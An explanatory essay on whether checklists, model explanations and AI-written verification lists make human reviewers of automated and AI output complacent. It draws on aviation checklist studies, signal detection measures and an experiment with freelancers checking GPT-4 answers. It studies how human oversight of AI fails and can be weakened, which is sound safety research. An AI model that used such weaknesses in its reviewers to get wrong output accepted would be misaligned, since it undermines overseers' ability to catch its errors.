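# Do review checklists and model explanations make human overseers more complacent?

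## What is complacency in a reviewer, and how can it be measured?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The person may be a radiologist reading a computer's marks on a scan, a programmer reading generated code, or an online rater paid a small fee to judge answers. A rater who has no specialist knowledge of the subject is called a lay reviewer. Lawmakers and AI developers both rely on human review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and names one psychological hazard for overseers, the tendency to defer to the machine.

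A lay reviewer who has to accept or reject an AI system's answer often cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is right. The people who design the process therefore provide a review aid, which may be a checklist of things to look for, an explanation written by the model, quoted passages from a source, or a critique from a second model. A good aid reduces the time and effort needed to check the answer. But an aid may also give the reviewer a reason to stop looking, because a completed checklist or a fluent explanation can make it feel as if someone has already checked the answer.

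This worry applies to scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods give the reviewer an aid that another AI wrote, so they depend on the aid making wrong answers easier to catch.

### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Whether to check at all also depends partly on whether the benefits justify the effort. Spot-checking is sensible for a system that errs once in a million cases, but it will occasionally let an error through, so a missed error does not by itself prove complacency. The psychologist Brooke Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, similarly defines complacency as relying on a system while failing to evaluate its performance adequately,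 and extends the definition to AI.

Automation bias means using an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Macnamara defines it more narrowly, as favouring an automated system's output over a human expert's judgement even when the system is less accurate. The wider definition suits lay reviewers better because they usually have no expert to compare with the system.

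Researchers first studied both in settings such as aviation, including an experiment with cockpit checklists, and named two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. Reviewers of AI output can make both. A reviewer makes an omission error if a second model's critique lists two small flaws in an answer but misses a serious third, and the reviewer deals with those two and accepts the answer. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting a model's explanation that a source supports a figure, even though the source is on the screen and contradicts it.

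Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Macnamara calls a settled habit of under-reliance algorithmic aversion, in which people avoid algorithms even where the algorithms outperform them. Over-reliance is hard to measure because a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI did not cause it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measures how often the person switched, separately for right and wrong advice. Where a dataset contains no first answers, the paper estimates switching from a control group that worked without AI. Other studies count all accepted errors, which can give quite different figures for the same behaviour.

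### Why accuracy is the wrong score

The plainest way to score a reviewer is by the share of correct decisions. An invented example shows how badly this can go.

Suppose 10 of 100 AI outputs are wrong. Without an aid, a reviewer catches 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects 15 of the 90 correct outputs, so 81 of the 100 decisions are correct. With an aid, the same reviewer catches 4 errors and wrongly rejects 4 correct outputs, so 90 decisions are correct. The reviewer is more accurate overall with the aid but misses two more errors.

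| Invented example | Unaided | Aided | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 90 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 16.7% | 4.4% | 0% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong. Accuracy combines the two, weighted by how common errors are. When there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, a small improvement on the correct outputs can outweigh a large loss on the wrong ones. The last column shows the extreme case, in which a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it matches the aided reviewer's accuracy.

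The aid in the example prevents 11 false alarms but lets 2 more errors through, so it is worth having only if a missed error does less than 5.5 times the harm of a false alarm. That may well be true for restaurant tips, but it would not be for drug doses. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to make this comparison, so results have to be split by whether the AI was right.

### Sensitivity and response bias

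When a reviewer catches fewer errors with an aid, the aid may have made wrong answers harder to recognise, or it may have made the reviewer more willing to accept answers. These problems need different fixes. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, can distinguish them.

In this theory, each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The suspicion levels for the two kinds of output therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer picks a threshold, called the criterion, and rejects any output whose suspicion level exceeds it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs above it.

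Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations: how well the reviewer tells wrong from right. Response bias is where the reviewer puts the criterion: how ready the reviewer is to accept. Write H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

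d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A c of zero means that the reviewer favours neither answer. With errors as the thing to detect, a positive c is a leaning towards acceptance and a negative c a leaning towards rejection. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. In a reviewer, that would be good discrimination with a quick trigger. (The labels are a matter of choice, and papers differ. *Beyond AI advice* calls it a "hit" when someone accepts correct advice and a "false alarm" when someone accepts incorrect advice, the reverse of the convention used with errors.)

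Two people who discriminate equally well can get quite different accuracy scores. The memory researcher John Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two participants in a test of remembered faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old; the other has rates of 98% and 50%. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but their discrimination (d′) is 2.0 in both cases. The second person just says "old" more readily. Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of item. If an experiment showed reviewers only wrong outputs, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

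The distinction has had practical consequences for factory quality inspection. Inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the decline usually comes from response bias, meaning that the inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty. This explanation led to remedies that target the criterion, which would fail if tiredness were making faults harder to see.

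Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same pair of measures for people who oversee AI, and apply them to detecting unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors. A forum post, *Can we trust the judge*, makes a similar proposal for the human judges in debate, a scalable oversight method in which two AIs argue before a person. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well employees work with AI, define over-reliance in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* as a criterion that is too lenient given the harm a missed error would do. This definition seems the most useful, because the same criterion can be reasonable for one task and reckless for another.

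An aid can also shift the criterion toward rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models oversee recommendations on 19 tasks, and varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. The overseers caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, from 99.3% with no account of the checking to 100% with the most detailed one. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The evidence that exposed each error was always on display, so the result is limited evidence about hidden errors, and it cannot settle how people behave because the overseers were models. It does show that a high catch rate doesn't prove good judgement, since the most susceptible model caught errors while rejecting almost everything.

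For the invented reviewer, d′ is 1.22 and c is 0.36 without the aid, and d′ is 1.45 and c is 0.98 with it. The aid has, if anything, made wrong outputs easier to tell from right ones, but the reviewer lets more errors through because the increased readiness to accept outweighs the gain in discrimination. If the reviewer had kept the old criterion with the new d′, we would expect about 6.4 errors caught and 12.6 false alarms, both better than without the aid. With an aid like this, the reviewer's threshold is what needs fixing.

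However, d′ and c can be unreliable. Experiments on reviewers often include few wrong outputs, and with only ten, as in this example, one catch more or less changes d′ a lot. If the aided reviewer had caught three errors instead of four, d′ would have been 1.18, slightly worse than unaided. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers have to apply a correction, and they assume bell curves of equal width, which a simple accept-or-reject task can't verify. It is usually safest to read the catch rate alongside the false alarm rate and use d′ and c to help interpret them.

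### Skitka's test: same events, with and without an aid

People who work with an automated aid might miss errors simply because watching gauges is tedious, and a bored observer might overlook the same events without the aid. Linda Skitka tested this in an experiment described in *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on a research programme about automated decision aids.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint, and watch a set of gauges and press other buttons when a needle entered a red zone. The flights included 100 such events. Half the students had only these instruments, while the other half also had an automated monitoring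 aid, a panel that announced events and gave instructions for responding.

Skitka told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid missed six events, each a chance for an omission error. It gave a directive that the instruments contradicted on another six, where following it would be a commission error. It was correct on the remaining 88.

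Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average and caught about 59%, while unaided students missed 0.18 and caught about 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided catch rate as 65%, which does not match her reported average.) The scoring was generous because any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event.

Commission errors were even more common. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Unaided students received no directives, so these figures describe how aided students behaved but don't measure how much worse the aid made them.

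Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against the unaided group's 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided group scored 83.03 against 71.85, a gain of about eleven. On the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong, the aided group scored about six lower. As in the invented example, the total improved because the aid was usually right, but performance fell sharply in the cases where a human check was the only safeguard.

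The study is valuable because it has a control group. General inattention should have produced misses in both groups, since the events, the instruments and the competing joystick task were identical. The unaided students missed almost nothing, so the students were able to notice the events. Both groups reported equal effort and found the tasks equally difficult, and their joystick tracking did not differ significantly, so the aided students had apparently not stopped trying. Skitka concluded that automation bias does not come from a general tendency towards complacency, meaning slackness that a person would show anywhere. That conclusion does not rule out complacency in the sense defined above, which is specific to the system that the person is supposed to be checking.

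Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result well either. The students relied on the aid even though they believed, on average, that it announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 students answered after the flights, so they may partly reflect how students explained their own behaviour to themselves afterwards.

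Participants in the experiment could also check the aid with one glance at a gauge they all knew was correct. Lay reviewers of AI output, such as online raters judging a legal argument or a proof, usually have no equivalent. The study is therefore strong evidence that an aid can stop people from making checks they are able to make, but it provides no evidence about cases where they can't check.

### An account based on attention

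In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when a person has several things to do at once. Because the automated task seems to be taken care of, the person turns to the tasks that aren't automated and checks the raw instruments less often. Automation bias in decisions arises in a similar way. The person relies on the aid's message instead of looking at the evidence, or looks but takes in too little of the evidence to notice that it conflicts with the message.

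Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop. As long as the automation performs well, skipping a check does no harm, which encourages people to skip the next one. The habit can grow for a long time before the automation fails and an error reveals it. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

This fits Skitka's omission errors well, since a demanding joystick task competed with the gauges for her students' attention. But if the aid had freed attention for the joystick, tracking should have improved, and it did not improve significantly. Perhaps the tracking measure was too noisy to show a small gain, or perhaps people who stop watching one thing do not always use the attention this frees.

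The account also suggests how complacency should appear in the measures. If the unaided reviewer from the invented example examined only half the outputs, chosen at random, and approved the rest unread, catches would fall from 6 to 3 and false alarms from 15 to 7.5. In signal detection terms, d′ would drop from 1.22 to 0.86 and c would rise from 0.36 to 0.95. Skipping would therefore show up as both poorer discrimination and greater leniency, even though the reviewer's judgement of the outputs they read had not changed. Accuracy would rise from 81% to 85.5%, so paying the reviewer by accuracy would reward skipping checks.

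## Do checklists make people check more carefully or less?

If people stop checking because nothing bad happens when they skip a check, one remedy is to require them to go through a list every time, as airlines have done for decades. Airline pilots know their aircraft well and have read the same lists hundreds of times, so they are a good group in which to study what a checklist adds when people could do the checks without one, and how people come to neglect it.

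*Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016), a review of the research, traces the use of checklists to October 1935, when the aircraft that later became the B-17 bomber crashed shortly after take-off because its pilots had not released a new lock on the rudder and elevators. A checklist prevents this kind of error because nobody has to remember what comes next. An item such as "flaps" also directs the pilot's attention to a particular lever. Finally, a checklist leaves a spoken or written record, so the rest of the crew know that someone has completed the step.

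Checklists don't automatically make people check carefully. A pilot can give the right answer without looking at the lever. A crew that has finished the list may not think about anything that wasn't on it. And once a check has been recorded, people can look at the record instead of the aircraft.

The protection also depends on when the crew uses the list. *Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 field study by Degani and Wiener, distinguishes two methods. With a "do-list", the pilot reads an item, carries it out and goes on to the next, so if an interruption makes the pilot skip a line, nothing later in the procedure catches the omission. With "challenge-response", the more common method in airlines, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each item while the other looks at the control and reports its setting. The list is then a second check of work already done, and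 each pilot can also catch the other's mistakes.

### Ticking without looking

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews from the cockpit at one large US airline, over 72 flights and about 140 flight hours. They did not tell the crews what they were studying, and they took no notes in flight. On some night flights, a pilot took the checklist card out of its slot but turned on no light to read it by. Other pilots touched the card without taking it out and recited the items from memory. The pilot who was supposed to look at a control often gave the correct reply as soon as he heard the item, especially during the approach to landing, when he was busiest. Some crews called out several items together, then gave all the replies together. Degani and Wiener note that earlier researchers had found nuclear plant operators doing much the same thing, completing several steps before ticking them all off.

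In all these cases the replies sound right and the record is complete. But the pilot is answering from memory, and the checklist is meant to catch the times when he misremembers what he did.

Berman and Dismukes (2010) counted how often these habits occurred, which Degani and Wiener had not set out to estimate. They watched crews on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 194 deviations in the use of checklists, or about three per flight, according to *Give E-Checklists an A+* (2023), an article from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In 48 of the 194, the crew got the two-pass procedure wrong, for instance because one or both pilots skipped some or all of the set-up they were meant to do from memory. The checklist then no longer served as a second check on the skipped items.

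Pilots can also miss checklist items unintentionally when they are interrupted. According to the trade magazine AeroSafety World (2008), the sense of having finished one item prompts the pilot to start the next. An interruption breaks this chain and can leave the pilot with a false memory of having done a step, so that they sincerely report, for example, that the flaps are set when they are not.

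The worst known case is Northwest Airlines Flight 255, which crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, describes how communication and navigation errors distracted the crew as they taxied out. They skipped the Taxi checklist and never set the flaps. The first officer read out the next checklist, Before Takeoff, but only the Taxi checklist had an item for flaps. An automatic warning should have sounded but did not, for reasons that investigators could not determine. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground.

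The crew went through a checklist just before take-off, but it didn't include the one setting that was wrong. The accident shows that a completed checklist can mean little when nobody asks what it covered. It doesn't prove that people look less at unlisted things when they have a list than when they don't. Testing that would require an experiment that included a group without a list.

Adding items to a checklist doesn't always make people check more carefully. Degani and Wiener report a long-running disagreement over whether the list should cover every setting, with some people wanting only the critical ones because pilots may rush a long list or not use it. Their in-flight observations partly support the shorter list. When a list was long, crews tended to do the items as they read them, so they went through the items once instead of twice. Boeing's manual for the 757 shortened the list by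 leaving out anything the aircraft's computer monitored. Some airlines put those items back because computers fail too, as the take-off warning had in Detroit.

### When the list completes itself

An electronic checklist can keep track of which items are done, and it can also do some of the checking. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested both functions at NASA's Ames Research Center with twelve two-pilot crews from one large airline. Segal (1994) later analysed the video recordings and gives the fullest description of the test in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*.

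Four crews used an ordinary paper checklist. Another four had a "manual-sensed" list on a touch screen. A pilot touched each item to acknowledge it, and the computer then checked whether the setting was correct. If it was, the list moved on, and if not, the item turned amber. The remaining four crews had an "automatic-sensed" list. When they called it up, the computer scanned the aircraft and immediately showed every completed item in green. It could sense about 70% of the items, and the pilots had to deal only with the rest. These crews finished the After Start checklist significantly faster than either of the other groups.

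After a day of training, each crew flew a series of short trips. On the last one, just after take-off from San Francisco, a fire warning flashed and sounded for nine seconds. Another aircraft reported a bird strike. There was no other sign of fire, but both engines had lost power, and the right one produced very little thrust. The crew had to decide what to do about the engines and return to the airport. Shutting down the left engine was an error because it left the aircraft depending on the much weaker right engine.

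All twelve crews landed safely, but six of them shut down an engine.

| | Paper | Manual-sensed | Automatic-sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crews that shut down an engine | 1 | 2 | 3 (one restarted it at once) |
| Observer's rating, communication and decisions (of 5) | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
| Observer's rating, workload management (of 5) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on the state of the aircraft as the list displays it. They found the same danger when crews carried out steps from memory, so the problem seems to come from anything that lets a crew get through the procedure without looking at the aircraft, whether or not a screen is involved. Segal adds from the recordings that as the checklist became more automated, crews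 discussed fewer pieces of information about their situation, by Mosier's count, but did not talk less overall.

However, an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout the same flights gave the automatic crews the highest overall ratings, as the table shows. For the emergency alone, he rated the manual crews lowest, and his ratings of the automatic and paper crews did not differ significantly. Two former airline captains scored the videos, but they gave almost everyone a 3 out of 5, so their scores don't help compare the checklists. The case against the automatic list therefore rests almost entirely on which crews shut down an engine.

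Later writers have made this result sound much firmer than it is. Aviation Today gives the figures as 25% with paper checklists and 75% with "auto-sensing equipment", without mentioning how few crews there were. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75% of pilots complied. Segal's description of the scenario includes no such advice. In his account, the misleading signal was the nine-second fire warning, which all twelve crews received.

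The difference affects what the experiment tests. If only the electronic list gave bad advice, we can learn little from the comparison about whether a self-completing list makes people check less, because the paper crews had no bad advice to follow. The comparison does bear on that question if every crew got the same warning. Segal's account is more detailed and he worked from the recordings, so I give it more weight. Both versions may be partly right, because a procedure for an engine fire normally includes a step for shutting the engine down, and a crew that called up the procedure would have had that step in front of them.

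Even on Segal's account, the samples are too small to support the conclusion. One of the four crews with paper lists shut down an engine, compared with three of the four with automatic lists. If the type of list had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 49% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the shutdown rate runs from about 1% to 81% for the paper crews and from about 19% to 99% for the automatic crews. If the true rates were 25% and 75%, a study would need roughly 15 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Segal notes that Mosier ran no rigorous statistical test. The result is a reason to worry about self-completing lists, but it is no basis for estimating how much harm they do.

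However, Myers reports that Boeing, which introduced an electronic checklist on its 777 airliner in the 1990s, found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones in an unpublished simulator study. The figure comes from the manufacturer, and it is hard to assess because Myers doesn't give the number of crews or define the errors.

Boorman, who worked at Boeing, and a colleague looked through several hundred accidents between 1978 and 2001 and selected 81 for close study. They estimated the probability that each accident involved a checklist error, and the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities for each accident and added up the results. By this method, a basic electronic list with no connection to the aircraft's systems would have prevented 8.3 accidents, and the 777's list, which senses many settings,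 would have prevented 15.2. An imagined future version that also alerted crews when they had not completed a critical list would have prevented 19.5.

Boorman says that he and his colleague were not unbiased, and that nobody had tested their estimates experimentally. Even with better estimates, their method would miss any accidents that an electronic list would have caused on flights that went well with paper, because they replayed only flights that had ended in accidents. Wixted warned against this kind of one-sided test.

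Still, the basic version, which cannot sense anything, already provided more than half of the estimated benefit of the 777's list. It holds the crew's place after an interruption, jumps back to a line they skipped, and withholds the words "checklist complete" until every item is done. Those features address the slips that crews make on paper, and crews still have to look at the controls.

This also suggests how both sets of results could be true. Boeing designed its list to prevent errors in carrying out a procedure, such as skipping lines or losing one's place. The NASA crews who shut down the wrong engine had misjudged what was wrong with the aircraft, though they may have carried out their procedure correctly. A list does little to prevent that kind of misjudgment and could even make it worse. When the 777's systems display a fault message, the electronic checklist automatically queues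 the matching procedure, which helps if the message is right but directs the crew to the wrong procedure if it is not. Myers lists a related weakness in the B-2 bomber's display, which shows each warning separately and leaves the pilot to connect several of them to a single underlying fault.

### Reminding people to verify

Linda Skitka ran a second experiment to test whether reminding people to look would keep them looking. It used the same simulated flights, fallible aid and reliable instruments as her first. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

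Skitka also varied the prompts and the training. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. Crews also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, some learned that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group also had instructions to verify every directive.

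None of the three measures (the "Verify" prompt, a second person, or telling people they must verify) had a significant effect on either kind of error.

Training students about the errors reduced the number of wrong directives they followed, but did not significantly change omission errors. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong directives, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who had learned only that they could check. Students who had learned that they must check followed 3.31. The trained students still followed 43% of the directives that their own instruments contradicted. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, and no version of the training, the prompt or the crew made a significant difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version of the study.

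The split between the two errors makes sense if people need a prompt to check. When a directive appears on the screen, a person who has learned that directives can be wrong may treat it as a reason to glance at the gauge. An omission error begins when the aid reports nothing, so nothing brings the training to mind. A checklist ought to have an advantage over a warning here, since it prompts the person to look at the gauge whether or not the aid has reported anything.

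The "Verify" prompt probably failed for a different reason. It appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it gave students no clue which ones to doubt, and they could have learned to ignore it within minutes. The study had 48 crews with the prompt and 48 without, which was enough to rule out a large benefit but not a small one. A reduction of half an error per crew could easily have gone unnoticed.

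Skitka's comparison counted omission and commission errors, but not how often the trained students ignored correct directives. So we can't say whether the successful training made them better at telling correct directives from wrong ones or just more reluctant to follow any directive. The training also came immediately before the flights, so its effect after a month of uneventful work is unknown.

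Professional pilots also seem to skip checks they know they should make. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators that could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine without checking those indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

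Experience may add a risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Degani and Wiener saw that pilots who knew a checklist well were tempted to recite it from memory. A novice has to read the card but may not understand what each item requires, and these studies do not show that novices gain more from a checklist overall. Skitka's students and the airline pilots did different tasks, so their error rates can't be compared.

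### Which features help

The best-supported checklist feature is one that keeps the user's place and makes a skipped item obvious. People have been shown to skip items, and this feature addresses that slip without making them less vigilant elsewhere. The estimate of its value comes from Boeing, but the mechanism is simple enough that I expect it to help in most kinds of work.

It also seems to help if people do the work first and use the list afterwards. The evidence comes from observation rather than a controlled comparison. Berman and Dismukes found that in about a quarter of the deviations they recorded, crews did not go back over their work with the list, and Degani and Wiener saw long lists encourage the same habit. This favors short lists, but they leave more out, and someone needs to decide how the crew will handle the omitted items.

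Checklist items should be worded so that they are hard to answer without looking. "Flaps set" has the same correct reply on every flight, so a pilot can give it out of habit. Asking for the number on the flap indicator gives the pilot more reason to read it, at least when the number varies from flight to flight. No experiment described here compared the two wordings, but Degani and Wiener heard instant replies, as one would expect from items that always have the same answer. Skitka's results point in a similar direction, since naming the specific mistake reduced it but a general instruction to verify did not.

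Visible actions may help a second person to check. In the NASA simulator, the pilots who were flying looked at their colleague's checklist display significantly more often when the colleague had to touch each item than when the list was on paper or was completed automatically. Segal suggests that the hand moving towards the screen gave them something to monitor. He could not show that this led to better decisions, and two of the four crews who used the touch checklist still shut down an engine.

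Automatic completion is the feature whose overall effect is least certain. It saves time and may well prevent skipped steps, but it also removes a prompt for crews to look for themselves. Myers cites guidance from the US regulator that crews may still need to call out loud some items the computer has already checked, so that everyone stays aware of the state of the aircraft.

Most of these features depend on the user knowing how to make the check. A pilot who reads "flaps" knows where to look and what the right setting is, and needs only the reminder. A reviewer looking for an unknown error in a piece of writing or a calculation may have nothing like an instrument reading to check. An item such as "Is the conclusion justified?" can remind the reviewer to consider the question, but a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may have no way to answer it.

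## Do checklists help lay reviewers find errors in AI output?

The aviation results are weak evidence of how checklists affect lay reviewers, because these reviewers often lack the knowledge that pilots bring to a checklist.

To measure a checklist's effect directly, an experiment has to show two groups the same AI answers, give only one group the checklist, and report results separately for right and wrong answers. Of the studies described here, only the second experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) does this. The others looked at things close to a checklist, such as the work of recording an error, a warning before the task, or a compulsory approval step.

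### Six points to verify

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through the website Upwork, all of whom had already completed a short version of the task. Each freelancer judged 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Few of the freelancers had any background in these subjects.

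For each question, the freelancers first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer, with reasoning, from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the freelancers also received a list of six points to research, each with a priority, which the same model had written to help people check that answer. Everyone gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI chatbots, and gave a final probability. Recchia and colleagues counted a response as correct if the final probability for the right answer was above 50%.

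One of the Lojban questions asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B. GPT-4 chose A on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". The table below summarizes the six points on GPT-4's list. The last column, which the freelancers did not see, gives an assessment of whether settling each point could help anyone choose between A and B.

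| Point to verify | Priority | Could it decide between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| What *klaku* means | High | Yes |
| What *krixa* means | High | Yes |
| Whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" | Medium | No, both options have them |
| Whether the closing words mean "can only" | Medium | No, both options have them |
| Whether a better translation exists | Low | No, the choice is only between A and B |
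| Whether any idiom or nuance affects the translation | Low | Possibly |

Recchia and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4 was right in this example. Still, it shows a list at its best, because the two points that matter come first and reviewers can check them in a dictionary. One participant's screen recording shows a search for both words that brought up an entry defining *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. But half the list doesn't help with the decision, and a reviewer has to understand the question fairly well to notice that.

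| Correct responses | With list | Without list | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 freelancers | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

Overall, the list made no significant difference to accuracy. Based on the published averages and spreads, its effect was probably between three percentage points worse and one point better. Recchia and colleagues designed the study to detect an improvement of about eight points, so this is good evidence against a large benefit. A freelancer who accepted every AI answer unread would have scored 75%, so neither group improved its accuracy by doing about 16 hours of research per person.

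The list does not appear to have made people more complacent. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by the same amount, and their accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly. When GPT-4 was right, the freelancers with the list moved towards its answer less than those without it (p = 0.028). This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the list made people slightly less sure of correct answers without helping them reject wrong ones. That would make them worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though not through the complacency that critics of checklists usually worry about.

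More worryingly, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer during the research, even on the questions it had got wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when the freelancers earned a bonus for each correct response.

Some of that rise could be reasonable, since a person who searches for 20 minutes and finds nothing against an answer should usually trust it a little more. But average confidence across all the wrong answers ought to fall. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. A reviewer who starts out 75% confident in the AI should rise to about 80% after finding nothing and drop to about 33% after finding a contradiction. Over many wrong answers, the reviewer's average confidence would be about 66%, below the starting 75%. These figures are invented, but informative research will lower average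 confidence in wrong answers whenever reviewers judge the strength of their evidence correctly. The freelancers' confidence rose, so on these twelve questions they were probably reading too much into a search that found nothing, or counting weak agreement as support.

The freelancers' own accounts fit this. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same study, quotes several who became more confident in a wrong answer. One worked through the list looking for points that disagreed with the AI, found none, and took this as confirmation. Another found the legal material too hard to follow and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

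Ten more freelancers researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers or lists. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main experiment stayed close to the AI's own 75%. Among participants there who didn't get the list, the standard deviation was 4 points, less than the 6 points we would expect from luck alone if each person had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly. This could be explained by most people ending up with GPT-4's answer on most questions. The comparison with the ten freelancers is only suggestive, because Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately and did not assign them at random.

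### Why the list did not help

The list significantly reduced accuracy only in the first wave of the experiment. Recchia and colleagues were unhappy with their instructions and incentives in that wave, and changed several things before the second. They added a $15 bonus for each correct response. They let people stop early once more research seemed pointless, whereas the first group had to spend any remaining minutes checking other claims in the AI's answer. They also started the 20-minute timer after people had read everything. In the first wave, the instructions were to start it before opening the question, so people who had a list to read had less time left for research.

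Any of these changes could explain why the disadvantage disappeared, but chance could also explain it. With only 39 people in the second wave, a small harm could easily have gone undetected. A significant result in one wave and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the list worked differently in the two waves.

Other evidence suggests that people with the list used their time badly. Across both waves, freelancers with the list gained less from the research, measured from their second probability to their final one, than those without it (p < 0.001). So the problem seems to have come from following the list rather than reading it.

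Recchia and colleagues also asked subject experts to assess the lists for the twelve wrong answers. For each answer, the expert judged that at least one of the six points was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But on average only 39% of the points met that standard, or between two and three per list. Even among the points that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% did. A freelancer who worked down the list would have spent much of the 20 minutes on points that didn't help, perhaps instead of pursuing better ideas of their own.

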